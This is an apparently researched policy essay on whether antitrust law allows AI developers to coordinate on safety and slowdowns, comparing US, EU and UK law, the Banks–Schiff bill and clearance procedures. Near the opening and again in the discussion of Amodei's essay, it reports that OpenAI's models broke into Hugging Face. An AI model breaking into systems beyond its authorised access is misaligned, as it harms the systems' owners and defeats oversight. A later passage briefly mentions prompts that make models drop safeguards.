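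Recent experience also gives the claim little support. In August Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). The month before, OpenAI had confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Strong competition did not prevent that break-in, though one incident can't show that a less competitive industry would have been safer.

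### The evidence that rivalry cuts testing

Critics reply that rivalry can make developers less careful. Testing takes time, and a developer that spends an extra three months on it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Askell and colleagues, quoted in Lawfare, call this a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all of them were careful, but each expects to gain by cutting corners. Anthropic similarly says that one developer stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the wider deliberation it needs.

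Much of the writing on this subject takes it as obvious that competition pushes developers to neglect safety, and does not measure the effect. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues from incentives that intense commercial competition risks a race to the bottom on safety. A second article in Lawfare also argues from incentives, saying that competition already rewards developers for cutting corners.

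There is some direct evidence that competition can weaken safety precautions. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, whereas one tester had had six months with GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, which could explain some of the reduction. The same month, OpenAI said in a new version of its safety framework that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Its conditions for doing so included announcing the change and ensuring that the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully.

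The best measurements of how competition affects testing come from other industries. Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State, where private garages do the testing and drivers choose the garage. Garages with more local competitors passed a larger share of cars, apparently because a strict garage would lose customers to a lenient one. This resembles AI most closely when developers choose and pay their own auditors. The comparison is weaker when a developer tests its own model, because its customers do not usually want lenient tests.

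Both effects are probably real, and which is larger will depend on the risk. An opponent of exemptions can accept all of this evidence and still deny that companies should respond by making agreements with each other. For example, it would make more sense for New York to inspect lenient garages than to let them agree among themselves how many cars to test.

### When companies use safety as a cover

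The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the opinions of unnamed antitrust experts on whether AI companies need an exemption to coordinate a slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One warned of a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that restricted competition. The expert gave no examples, but American courts have dealt with several.

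In one case, makers of steel pipe kept a plastic rival out of a safety code. Builders run electrical wires through tubes called conduit, which in the 1970s were mostly steel. Indian Head made a plastic version that was cheaper to install and, according to its supporters, less likely to cause short circuits. It needed approval in the National Electrical Code, which a private body, the National Fire Protection Association, writes and many American governments adopt as law. In 1980 one of the association's expert panels supported approving the plastic conduit, but the members still had to vote on it at their annual meeting.

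The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plastic. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, supplied 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director and employees from divisions that did not sell electrical products. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in damages, tripled under antitrust law. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988.

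The steel companies said that burning plastic could give off toxic fumes, and some of them may have believed it. That makes the case a better warning, because a real danger and a commercial motive can support the same rule. A competition authority that had to accept any sincere safety concern would have struggled to act against the companies.

Another case, from 1969, is closer to an agreement on the pace of development. The Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. The companies had run a joint programme on pollution control since the 1950s, sharing their patents and presenting it as a public service. The department alleged that they had agreed not to compete in developing the equipment and to hold it back until all of them were ready to install it. They settled that year without admitting the charge and promised not to restrain such development,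 so no court decided whether the allegation was true. If it was, a programme meant to protect public health had delayed cleaner cars for over a decade.

These cases show why someone should be able to examine a safety agreement, but they aren't evidence that most such agreements are shams, since nobody sues over the honest ones. They also suggest that ordinary competition law is slow. Indian Head waited eight years for its final judgment, and the carmakers' programme ran for well over ten years before the government sued.

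Ferguson is suspicious of the AI companies less because of history than because of their requests. They asked for regulations, which could make it expensive for a newcomer to enter the market, and an exemption, which would allow the incumbents to coordinate. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao, who are outside the government, reach a similar conclusion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), a Washington Monthly article, they describe the call for an exemption as "a ruse".

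The combination of requests is weak evidence of bad faith, because a developer that was genuinely frightened of its own technology would also want rules to bind companies that refused to slow down, and permission to start slowing down before the rules arrived. A slowdown could also hurt the companies that proposed it, because a leader that stops while its challengers continue gives up its lead. In the passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic warned that a pause might let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically".

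The terms of a proposed slowdown are therefore a better test of whether it would protect leading developers from competition. If only the few most capable developers had to slow down, smaller companies would narrow the gap. The leaders would be protected if every developer had to meet costly requirements, or if they could decide when a newcomer was safe enough to join them.

### Why public authorities should set the limits

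Even if developers' motives are entirely good, there is an objection to letting them decide how quickly AI should advance, because their decision affects people who have no say in it. Patients may wait longer for a treatment that a delayed model would have helped to discover, while releasing a model too early may expose everyone to attack. In a speech in Berlin in March, Ribera said that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs", according to the European Commission.

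On 4 October, Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, dismissed a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves. She called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and asked Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey also preferred regulation in advance to an exemption, arguing that AI developers had already shown that their incentives did not protect the public.

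A public rule also has practical advantages over a private agreement. It binds companies that would never have signed an agreement, and a regulator can punish those that break it. Members of a private agreement can leave when waiting becomes expensive, which is likely to be when the next model is most valuable.

This argument also explains why many competition lawyers do not want their own authorities to make the decision. Another survey respondent thought that weighing lost competition against safety was beyond the agencies' remit and expertise, and perhaps contrary to the Supreme Court's *Professional Engineers* ruling. Ferguson told lawmakers in April that the FTC should not be the overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

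The weakness of this case is that public authorities may not act. CAISI has no power to delay a model, and Congress has not given that power to anyone else. Khan wants Congress to legislate. Hanley and Rao also see a lack of leadership in Washington. They accept that the companies may need to hold safety talks until the government takes over, and their article is about how to structure those talks. Ferguson offers less of a solution, because he distrusts the companies' requests for regulation as well as their request for an exemption. His position leaves it to the president to set any common pace of development, and each company will choose its own if the president does not.

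In Europe, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said on 16 September, the day before Ribera's speech, that she would invite the leading developers to discuss how to support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Her statement is compatible with Ribera's if the Commission means to set the pace itself or to support decisions that each company makes alone. If it means to support an agreement between the companies, Ribera's department would have to consider whether that agreement broke Article 101.

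### What a safety body may ask of companies

On this view, a legislature should set any common pace for AI development, or empower a regulator to do so. A developer that delays a model because the law requires it has not made an agreement with anyone. The EU's AI Office can already restrict a model's access to the market, but it would have to justify the restriction for that particular model, so an industry-wide limit would probably need new legislation. Companies may campaign together for such a law, since American antitrust law generally protects joint requests to government. Even the subscribers suing four developers over an alleged slowdown agreement do not object to joint campaigning of this kind, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

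A safety body without such powers has to be more careful, because its encouragement would not make an unlawful agreement lawful. In the 1930s American oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and argued in court that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that the officials' informal approval gave the companies no immunity. Under EU law, too, government encouragement is not a defence, although a company can defend itself by showing that the law required its conduct.

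In the case of the two developers whose next models both give worrying help to cyberattackers, AISI could test each model, give each developer its own results and advise it to wait six months. It could publish the standard it applied, so that every developer knew what to expect. It could also warn all developers about a new method of attack without revealing whose model had the weakness. Each developer would then decide alone whether to wait, so there would be no agreement between them.

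The risk begins when AISI passes promises between developers. If one developer says it will wait only if the other does, and AISI relays this offer and then the other's acceptance, the two have probably made an agreement without ever meeting. Passing on a launch date could have a similar effect, because a developer that knows its rival will not release a model before June can safely delay its own. AISI should therefore ask about release plans in separate meetings and keep the answers to itself.

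These precautions would protect the developers legally, but they would also prevent a worried developer from getting the assurance it most wants, that its rival will wait too. A regulator could provide that assurance by ordering both to wait. AISI and CAISI can only give both the same advice and hope they take it.

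## The case for approved safety cooperation between AI companies

If competition law clearly allowed the conversation, a developer could ask its rival whether it will also wait. Supporters of approved safety cooperation want the law to allow these conversations on conditions, such as telling an authority first. Few want a general antitrust exemption for AI companies. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, asks for clearer protection of good-faith safety work but accepts that AI markets already show signs of concentration and that authorities should keep watching them.

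### Work that companies would have to do together

Rival developers could test each other's models, tell each other about incidents and near misses, share safety methods, pool computing power for tests and write common standards. They could do any of this and still compete on their products. They could also agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold, but this is the hardest kind of cooperation to defend in court because it would suspend part of the competition.

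Cooperation could also help a safety body directly. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* considers the voluntary arrangement under which American developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Several developers might allow more time, but not if competitors would use it to launch first. If they all agreed to 60 days, CAISI would have twice as long to test, but the developers would also have agreed to delay their products.

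Another example is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on large numbers of answers from another developer's model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that Chinese companies were copying their models this way on an industrial scale. Each company sees only some of the suspicious accounts and prompts, so they would detect the copying more easily if they shared that information. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

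Distillation is partly a safety problem, because a copy does not reliably keep the original's safeguards, and anyone can download and alter an openly released copy. But the American companies would want to stop cheap copies even if they were safe. An authority that approved joint action would need to check that the companies did not also use it against legitimate customers or smaller rivals.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the most detailed plan for a joint pause, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the plan, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it. News of the failure goes to the other developers, who then pause work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and reduced to an agreed level.

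A signed agreement would give the companies more assurance than separate decisions to pause, but at much greater legal risk. Felstead also considers a version in which each company hires the same auditor to run the tests and trigger the pauses. He finds this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still delay another's product. The commitments and checks that would keep the companies from breaking a pause would also be a plaintiff's evidence that an agreement exists.

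### Whether fear of the law prevents this work

Meserole's testimony is the best evidence that antitrust law discourages safety cooperation. He said the forum's members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason for the lack of cooperation.

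Legal caution could prevent safety cooperation even if nobody forbids it. Suppose a researcher finds a weakness that probably affects a competitor's model too. She needs a lawyer's approval to call her counterpart there, but the review takes time and she has other work, so she never asks. Start-ups have fewer lawyers and are not members of the Frontier Model Forum.

A similar problem arose in cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies had little reason to exaggerate the problem, since it reflected badly on the law they enforced.

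Nobody seems to have measured how much safety work AI companies have abandoned. Most of the witnesses are developers or their representatives, who would benefit from an exemption. The Just Security article was written by people who had given input to the sponsors of an exemption bill through a group called the Law Reform Institute. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating. Its statement that American companies are not working together against distillation seems to conflict with Bloomberg's report in April 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were doing so. Perhaps the companies were sharing signs of copying but had not planned a joint response, which would fit Meserole's account.

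The joint testing by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 is limited evidence that AI companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. The two companies evaluated each other's models, but only models they had already released. Felstead raises the possibility that they avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators, but a developer has other good reasons to keep an unreleased model away from a competitor, which could learn how it works and when it will launch. The exercise shows more clearly that two rivals could do useful safety work together without an exemption.

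On 15 September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. He compared the work to safety cooperation between airlines.

If three of the largest developers can work together under existing law, fear of that law does not prevent all cooperation. But Lehane was talking about safety in general, which is different from agreeing on launch dates. The fear probably most discourages quick, informal contact between researchers, and agreements on the pace of development, where the legal danger is real.

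### New guidance and clearance letters

Antitrust law became harder to interpret in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had described "safety zones" for joint projects that were unlikely to harm competition. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and had not kept up with the case law. Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner who was not yet chairman, voted against withdrawing them.

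In February 2026, with Ferguson now chair, the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance. The research organization RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and several others asked that the guidance cover cooperation on AI security. The agencies could also issue a separate statement on AI before finishing the general guidelines, as they did on cyber threats in 2014.

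On 8 July the Justice Department's Antitrust Division revived its business review letters. A company describes its plan, and the Division states in a letter whether it currently intends to challenge it. According to *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Division issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, then stopped when the Biden administration took office.

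A reply generally took three to six months, and the firm warns that it may now take longer because the Division is short of staff. The Division can move faster. In 2020, it issued nine letters as companies sought clarity during the pandemic, and it and the FTC promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A similar promise for AI safety requests would largely answer the objection that the letters come too late.

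Companies take some risk by asking for a letter. They have to hand over all the relevant data, and the Division may decline to answer or may object to the plan. A favourable letter reflects only the Division's present intentions and does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. Under its rules, the Division can still sue later, though according to the same rules it has never criminally prosecuted a company after a favourable letter if the company had disclosed everything.

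### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July. Banks's office presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). The bill's supporters include Google and the AI advocacy group Encode AI, according to a summary from Schiff's office (2026).

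The bill goes well beyond espionage. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
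- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these
- weak protection against unauthorized access that could lead to any of them or would benefit one of the four countries

Companies could exchange information about these risks and help one another deal with them. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, if they first sent the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The text requires notice only for these delays and limits, although Schiff's office says in its summary that companies must give notice "before any coordinated action".

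The two developers whose next models help cyberattackers could use this procedure for their six-month delay. They could begin the delay as soon as they sent their notice, because the bill contains no waiting period and does not require the Division's approval. If a customer sued them, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose.

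This test is hard to meet. If one developer was behind schedule and privately welcomed the extra six months, the customer's lawyers could use its emails to make a good argument that it also had a commercial purpose. The test should deter sham agreements, but it may leave a cautious company lawyer almost as worried as before.

The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the agreement if the developers failed this test. The Attorney General could also stop an honest agreement by showing that it was reasonably likely to increase the overall risk, for example because a Chinese developer would use the six months to catch up with a less safe model. Antitrust lawyers are poorly placed to judge that, and CAISI or the intelligence agencies would know much more.

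The bill nevertheless gives no safety body a role. The notice goes only to the Antitrust Division, which must keep it from the public and may use it "solely" for seeking an injunction. The Division could probably consult CAISI while preparing such a case, but it could not easily forward the notice so that CAISI could test the models for its own purposes. CAISI and the public might not know that two leading companies had stopped work because of a danger unless the companies told them. Congress could fix this with a small amendment requiring the companies to send CAISI a copy and letting CAISI advise the Attorney General within a fixed time.

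The U.S. House of Representatives' bill of the same name, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), had nine sponsors from both parties and went to the Judiciary Committee. In September, one unnamed person told Bloomberg that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. Bloomberg wrote in the same story that any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

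### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive took a specialist argument to the public in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, and thought a more capable group of AI agents could have caused catastrophic damage. He believed even an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger.

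Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step raised the antitrust problem, and Amodei wrote that some of the most useful coordination would need government support.

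He asked for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. But if the two developers were allowed only to discuss the danger, and not to agree on limits, their promise to wait six months would still be open to challenge. The request reported in October was larger, and Law360 described it as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

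Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that the industry should "pace the frontier", and said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI posted that "Dario is right". Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation, and President Trump called existential fears about AI a hoax. Lehane described OpenAI's work with its rivals the next day, and Ferguson gave his speech about alarm bells.

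On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged slowdown. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's answer as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

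No court had ruled on the claim when Stan wrote, and publicly agreeing with someone's opinion is very different from promising to slow down. But the suit supports one part of the argument about chilling, because the plaintiffs use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. A lawyer who reads that may advise other companies not to ask in public whether their safety work is lawful.

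The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord advocated steps similar to Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. A company can admit evaluators without its rivals' agreement, so that step needs no antitrust exemption. The accord's commitments are voluntary and do not suspend the Sherman Act. The exemption bid that Law360 reported in October suggests the companies did not think the accord had solved their problem.

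By November, Amodei was asking for legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the pacing of AI development. This brought him closer to the critics who want public authorities to set the limits. Felstead had pointed out in June that a law ordering developers to stop at defined thresholds would also largely remove the antitrust problem.

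### The routes compared

Until Congress passes such a law, developers can use several existing procedures. Miller notes that these give different degrees of protection and oversight. The table compares the main procedures with new guidelines and the proposed exemption.

| Route | Who decides | How long it takes | Protection | Formal say for a safety body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Antitrust Division | Usually three to six months, perhaps longer now | The Division says it does not currently intend to sue; others still can | None |
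| FTC advisory opinion | The FTC's commissioners or staff | Often months | The FTC will not act against good-faith reliance on a commissioners' opinion before it withdraws the opinion; staff advice is weaker | None |
| Notification under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Nobody approves it; a court decides if someone sues | Companies file within 90 days of signing | Courts weigh benefits against harms, and award actual instead of triple damages; limits on output are excluded | None |
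| New guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | The inquiry began in February 2026 | Companies learn how the agencies would judge them; courts, states and customers are not bound | None, though it can comment |
| Exemption in the Banks–Schiff bill | Congress creates it; courts apply it | Unknown for the law; immediate for companies afterwards | A full defence, including against customers, for companies that prove their purpose | None |
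| Voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act | A senior official sponsors it and the Attorney General must approve | Probably months | A defence against federal and state antitrust claims for conduct within the agreement | None as such, but its parent department could sponsor |

The research act suits joint testing better than a pause. Congress passed it to encourage joint research, and Felstead thinks a well-drafted safety project could qualify. Just Security considers this less likely, because researchers who need to warn each other quickly will not usually have a formal contract they could report to the antitrust agencies. Felstead would amend the act to cover temporary, reviewable limits on output that respond to a specific danger.

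Section 708 involves much closer supervision. Congress wrote it to let competitors cooperate when the country faces a threat to national defence, a term that includes protecting critical infrastructure. An agreement's sponsor, a role the president can delegate to senior Senate-confirmed officials, must certify that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chair, must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the same purpose. Both competition authorities monitor how the companies carry out the agreement.

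In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 of the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. The agreement took effect about three months after the first public meeting. Such agreements have mainly helped the government get more of something, such as masks or tanker capacity, so using one to slow an industry would be new. It would also require much more government involvement than Amodei called for in his essay.

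For a safety body, though, this may be the best of the existing routes, because each agency would judge the questions it understands. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, could probably sponsor the agreement. CAISI's specialists could say whether six months was long enough, and the Attorney General would judge whether the same result was possible with less harm to competition. The obstacle is political, since the administration that would have to sponsor the agreement has already dismissed the companies' request for an exemption.

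The Banks–Schiff exemption is modeled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC declared that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Congress still passed the act 20 months later, because an agency's statement does not stop a customer or a state from suing. Just Security accepts that the act may have changed little about what was lawful, but says it made the law much clearer.

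The act is temporary, and a new exemption could have the same weakness. In June 2026, political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency were holding up a long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax. Companies that built a system for sharing safety information under a temporary exemption might have to shut it down when the exemption expired. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, by contrast, is permanent, though Congress has to renew most of that law.

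An American exemption would not protect the developers elsewhere. If they sell in Europe, DG COMP could still investigate their delay, even if they had notified Washington. Constantin points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that the only "soft safe harbour" it has since created for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. Companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions of EU law. They can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question, which is the nearest equivalent to a business review letter.

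### What the Chamber's experts preferred

On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published its survey of antitrust experts. The Chamber chose the respondents, whom it describes as coming from across the political spectrum. Their reasoning is useful, but they are not a representative sample of the profession.

The Chamber asked the experts to choose between existing law and "an exemption or guidance". The second option combined two very different remedies, and many respondents rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance. Several suggested business review letters or FTC advisory opinions, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies. At least one would accept either an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

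One respondent favored guidance because the agencies can amend or withdraw it when the technology changes, whereas a badly drafted exemption could stay in law for years. Another doubted that Congress would write a coherent exemption, but also wished they had more confidence in today's antitrust agencies. A third thought that a standard-setting organization might deal with safety concerns under the present rules. The steel companies' success in keeping out plastic conduit makes that option less reassuring.

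Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test methods and incident reports, where the legal risk is modest and the companies mainly need to reassure their lawyers. It would do less to protect an agreement to delay, because a favourable letter from the Justice Department or the FTC would not prevent private lawsuits. The four consumers sued without waiting for either agency.

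## Can competition law take safety into account?

The four consumers could win their lawsuit without the court considering whether the developers' models were dangerous. American judges condemn some agreements between competitors outright, whatever the companies' reasons. They weigh the rest, but generally count only effects on competition. In the EU and the UK, companies can defend an agreement that restricts competition if they prove that it does enough good. That leaves more room for safety arguments, although an agreement to pause development would still be hard to defend.

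### How American courts judge agreements

Since 1911, the Supreme Court has read section 1 of the Sherman Act as banning only unreasonable restraints of trade, because every contract restrains somebody's trade and a literal reading would ban almost all business contracts. Judges use two main tests to identify unreasonable restraints.

Under the per se rule, certain agreements are always unreasonable, including those to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. A private plaintiff still has to prove that the companies made the agreement and that it injured her, but the companies cannot defend it by showing that it did some good. The Supreme Court explained in a 1984 ruling, which Felstead quotes, that such agreements are very likely to harm competition.

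Under the rule of reason, the court examines the particular agreement in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that it substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing quality. If she does, the companies must show that it also has a benefit for competition, such as a better product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved this benefit in a less restrictive way.

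The choice of test often decides the case. In 2009, Michael Carrier, an American law professor, examined ten years of rule-of-reason judgments and found that plaintiffs had lost 97% of them at the first step.

Even a limit on output can sometimes escape the per se rule. In 1984, the US Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a cap on how many football games American colleges could show on television, because teams need some common rules before they have a game to sell. It still struck down the cap. AI developers would struggle to defend a pause with this argument, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

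### The engineers who thought competition was unsafe

The main American precedent on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had about 69,000 members, and its code of ethics banned them from competing on price. A client had to choose an engineer first and discuss the fee later. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers into cheap, careless designs and endanger the public.

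The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether bidding was dangerous. It called the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally gives the public better goods and services as well as lower prices, and judges had no authority to reopen that question for one industry. The Court said exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

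The Court extended this reasoning in later rulings. In 1986 it ruled against dentists in Indiana who refused to send X-rays to insurers, claiming that insurers would make bad decisions about treatment if they relied on X-rays alone. Four years later it ruled against lawyers in Washington who had stopped taking poor defendants' cases until the city paid them more, even though the justices were willing to assume that the higher pay had given those defendants better representation.

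Other judges have been more willing to consider public benefits. The engineers had argued that competition itself was dangerous, which is different from arguing that an agreement gives customers something better. In the plastic conduit case, the Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if experts base them on technical merit and the process guards against members' commercial bias. In 1993 a federal appeals court told a trial judge to consider more fully whether elite universities' agreement on financial aid had widened students' choices.

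In 1983 an appeals court in Chicago went further. It let the American Medical Association, which had told doctors to avoid chiropractors, defend this boycott on grounds of patient care. The association had to prove that its concern for patients was genuine and objectively reasonable, that this was its main motive, and that nothing less restrictive would have worked. It eventually lost. The trial judge accepted that the concern was genuine, but not that it had been reasonable throughout the boycott, and she thought the association could have addressed it less restrictively.

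That ruling remains unusual, but it offers AI developers a possible model. They could testify about their own motives, but they would need technical evidence, preferably from someone else, to show that their fear was reasonable and that weaker measures would fail.

Felstead suggests that courts might treat AI differently because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. This is a good reason to doubt that competition alone will produce safe models, but a weaker reason not to apply *Professional Engineers* to AI. A collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court had considered that engineers' work affects public safety.

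### The European defence and its British equivalent

Article 101 of the EU treaty works in two stages. Paragraph 1 bans agreements that restrict competition by object or by effect. A restriction by object is harmful by its nature, so the authority does not have to prove that it had any actual effect. This resembles the American per se rule, but under paragraph 3 the companies can still defend the agreement. They must prove all four of these conditions:

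- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Safety is not on this list, so developers would have to present it as a better product or as technical progress. The Commission accepted a similar argument about the environment in a decision published in 2000. Europe's main washing-machine makers had agreed to stop making and importing their least efficient models, which removed cheap machines from the shops. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition by object but approved it. Buyers would save on electricity, and the benefits to society from lower pollution appeared to be more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.

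EU courts have also allowed professional and sporting bodies to restrict competition for a legitimate public aim, such as the proper conduct of lawyers, even if the restriction does not meet the four conditions of Article 101(3). In December 2023 the Court of Justice made clear that this exception does not cover restrictions by object. Developers who agreed to pause would therefore probably have to rely on Article 101(3).

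In British law, section 9 of the Competition Act 1998 sets the same four conditions, and companies again have to prove that their agreement meets them. Since Brexit, the CMA and British courts have had more freedom to depart from EU precedents.

### The CMA's guidance on environmental agreements

The CMA has already been flexible about whose benefits count. Suppose delivery companies agree to use only electric vans and their prices rise. Normally the CMA would ask whether the people paying for deliveries got enough in return. Under its October 2023 guidance on environmental agreements, it will count the benefits to everyone in the UK if the agreement helps to fight climate change. It justified this by citing the scale and urgency of the threat and the UK's binding commitments to reduce emissions. It also invited companies to discuss their plans in advance and promised not to fine those that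 did so openly if it raised no objection.

Part of this reasoning applies to AI. The damage from a dangerous model, like the damage from carbon emissions, falls largely on people who did not buy the product. Counting only the benefits to a developer's customers would leave out most of the reason for a safety agreement.

But developers could not rely on the guidance directly, because it covers only environmental agreements. The CMA also reserves its most generous approach for agreements on climate change, excluding those on biodiversity, for example. Developers would have to persuade the CMA that AI is a comparable exception.

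The CMA also relies on targets that others have set. Parliament has limited emissions by law, so the CMA can check whether an agreement helps to meet those limits without choosing its own climate policy. No British law sets an acceptable level of risk from AI. The CMA could write similar guidance for AI under section 9 as it stands, but ministers or Parliament would need to set the goal, and AISI would need to help measure progress towards it.

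### Three kinds of cooperation under the three laws

Warning a rival about a security flaw is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. Suppose a developer finds that a type of prompt makes its model drop its safeguards, and sends the details to a rival whose model it suspects has the same weakness. An American court would apply the rule of reason, as it generally does to information exchanges, and a plaintiff would lose at the first step because the warning does not raise prices or make any product worse. In the EU and the UK, the exchange would not restrict competition by object or effect, so the developers would not need to meet the four conditions.

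The exchange becomes riskier if the developers leave other companies out or add commercial information, such as the repaired model's launch date. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition, raised both concerns about Project Glasswing, in which selected organizations use a restricted Anthropic model to secure their software. About 40 powerful companies can fix their systems before rivals outside the group, and they share technical data in private.

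ProMarket warned that a court could rule the exclusion illegal per se as a joint refusal to deal. American courts usually do so only if the group has market power or controls something that competitors need. The members might reply that wider access would help attackers, and CAISI could check that claim much more easily than a judge.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information through the Frontier Model Forum, according to the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group. Start-ups outside the forum could raise the same objection.

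Testing each other's unreleased models is harder to defend because the testers learn what a rival is about to sell and perhaps when. An American court would probably use the rule of reason here too. At the first step, a plaintiff could argue that a developer has less reason to hurry if it knows its rival is months from launching. The developers could answer at the second step that testing makes their models more reliable. *Professional Engineers* does not rule out this answer, because they would still be competing to sell better products. The developers could have difficulty at the third step if an outside evaluator such as METR could do the same tests without revealing anything to a competitor.

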